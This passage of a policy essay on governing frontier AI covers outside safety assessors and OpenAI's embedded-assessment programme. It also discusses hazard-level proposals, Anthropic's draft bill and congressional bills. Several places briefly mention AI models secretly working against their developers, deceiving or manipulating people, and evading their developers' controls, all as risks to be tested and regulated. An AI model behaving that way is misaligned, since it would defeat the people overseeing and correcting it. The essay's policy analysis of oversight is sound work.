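Outside assessors could make any of these limits more credible, whoever sets them. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Participants preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. An auditor under such an agreement can check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company that sets a very loose risk tolerance could still pass the audit.

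OpenAI presented its own programme partly as a way of meeting the Accord. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with four research organisations:

- *Apollo Research* will spend four months studying whether selected models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- *METR* will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
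- *Transluce* will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- *Goodfire* will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and may talk to the staff responsible, which is more access than most outside testers have had. The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face breach was far more limited. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly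 worse than a person's.

Critics compare the programme with the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September, and it falls short of that standard. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If other employees approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff. She argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

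OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, but not Altman's stronger promise. This seems a fair verdict on a first attempt. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help criminals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

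The more basic limitation is that the assessors will examine only the evidence about risk, and OpenAI would still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. The assessors can help establish whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and whether its monitors work, which would make any risk estimate more reliable.

### Hazard levels and the power to stop

Some proposals would move that decision to the government. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Senate leaders for binding standards set by government rather than AI companies (ARI, 2026). Developers now ask for rules as well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements, though a company can support regulation in general and still oppose a strict limit.

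The most detailed plan for matching safeguards to risk is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US policy proposal with no bill number or legislative text. It has three parts:

1. *A hazard scale.* The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of hazard for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, and the safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.
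2. *Federal examiners.* Teams of government staff would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check safeguards while the companies build the models.
3. *Accountability for defence AI.* Suppliers to high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to test their systems independently and disclose known risks. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties and civil liability.

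The scale copies the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Unlike company frameworks, it would require the same protection for two models with the same abilities, whoever built them, and a developer could not lower the standard because a rival had done so. The examiners would also have the access that OpenAI's assessors lack.

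The analogy is weaker for measurement. The hazard category of a nuclear facility depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. An AI model's hazard level would depend on tests, which can be inconclusive, as METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was. A scale published within six months would need regular revision and a rule for handling inconclusive results.

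A hazard level is also not a risk tolerance. If officials required strict usage limits for a model able to choose ransomware victims, they would be accepting the $11.5 million of added losses that remained, but they might never state or even calculate that figure. Government-set levels would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but officials could leave the tolerance as hidden as companies do now unless the law required them to publish it.

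Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. CNA reports, citing Politico, that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block only a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

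Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic has some reason to fear after the suspension in June. But the word "imminent" could exclude very serious risks. If a model carried a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, that would be 100 times the frequency that the British commission on dangerous substances considered unacceptable. Yet a judge might reasonably find that a disaster expected once in a century is not imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

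Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This prevents officials from blocking a model through delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default. A safer version might allow release after a missed deadline only for models below a specified capability threshold.

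Any of these bills would probably need the support of a president who opposes binding rules. Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Even if every Democrat voted to override, up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, though Anthropic's draft would override some of the laws the states have already passed.
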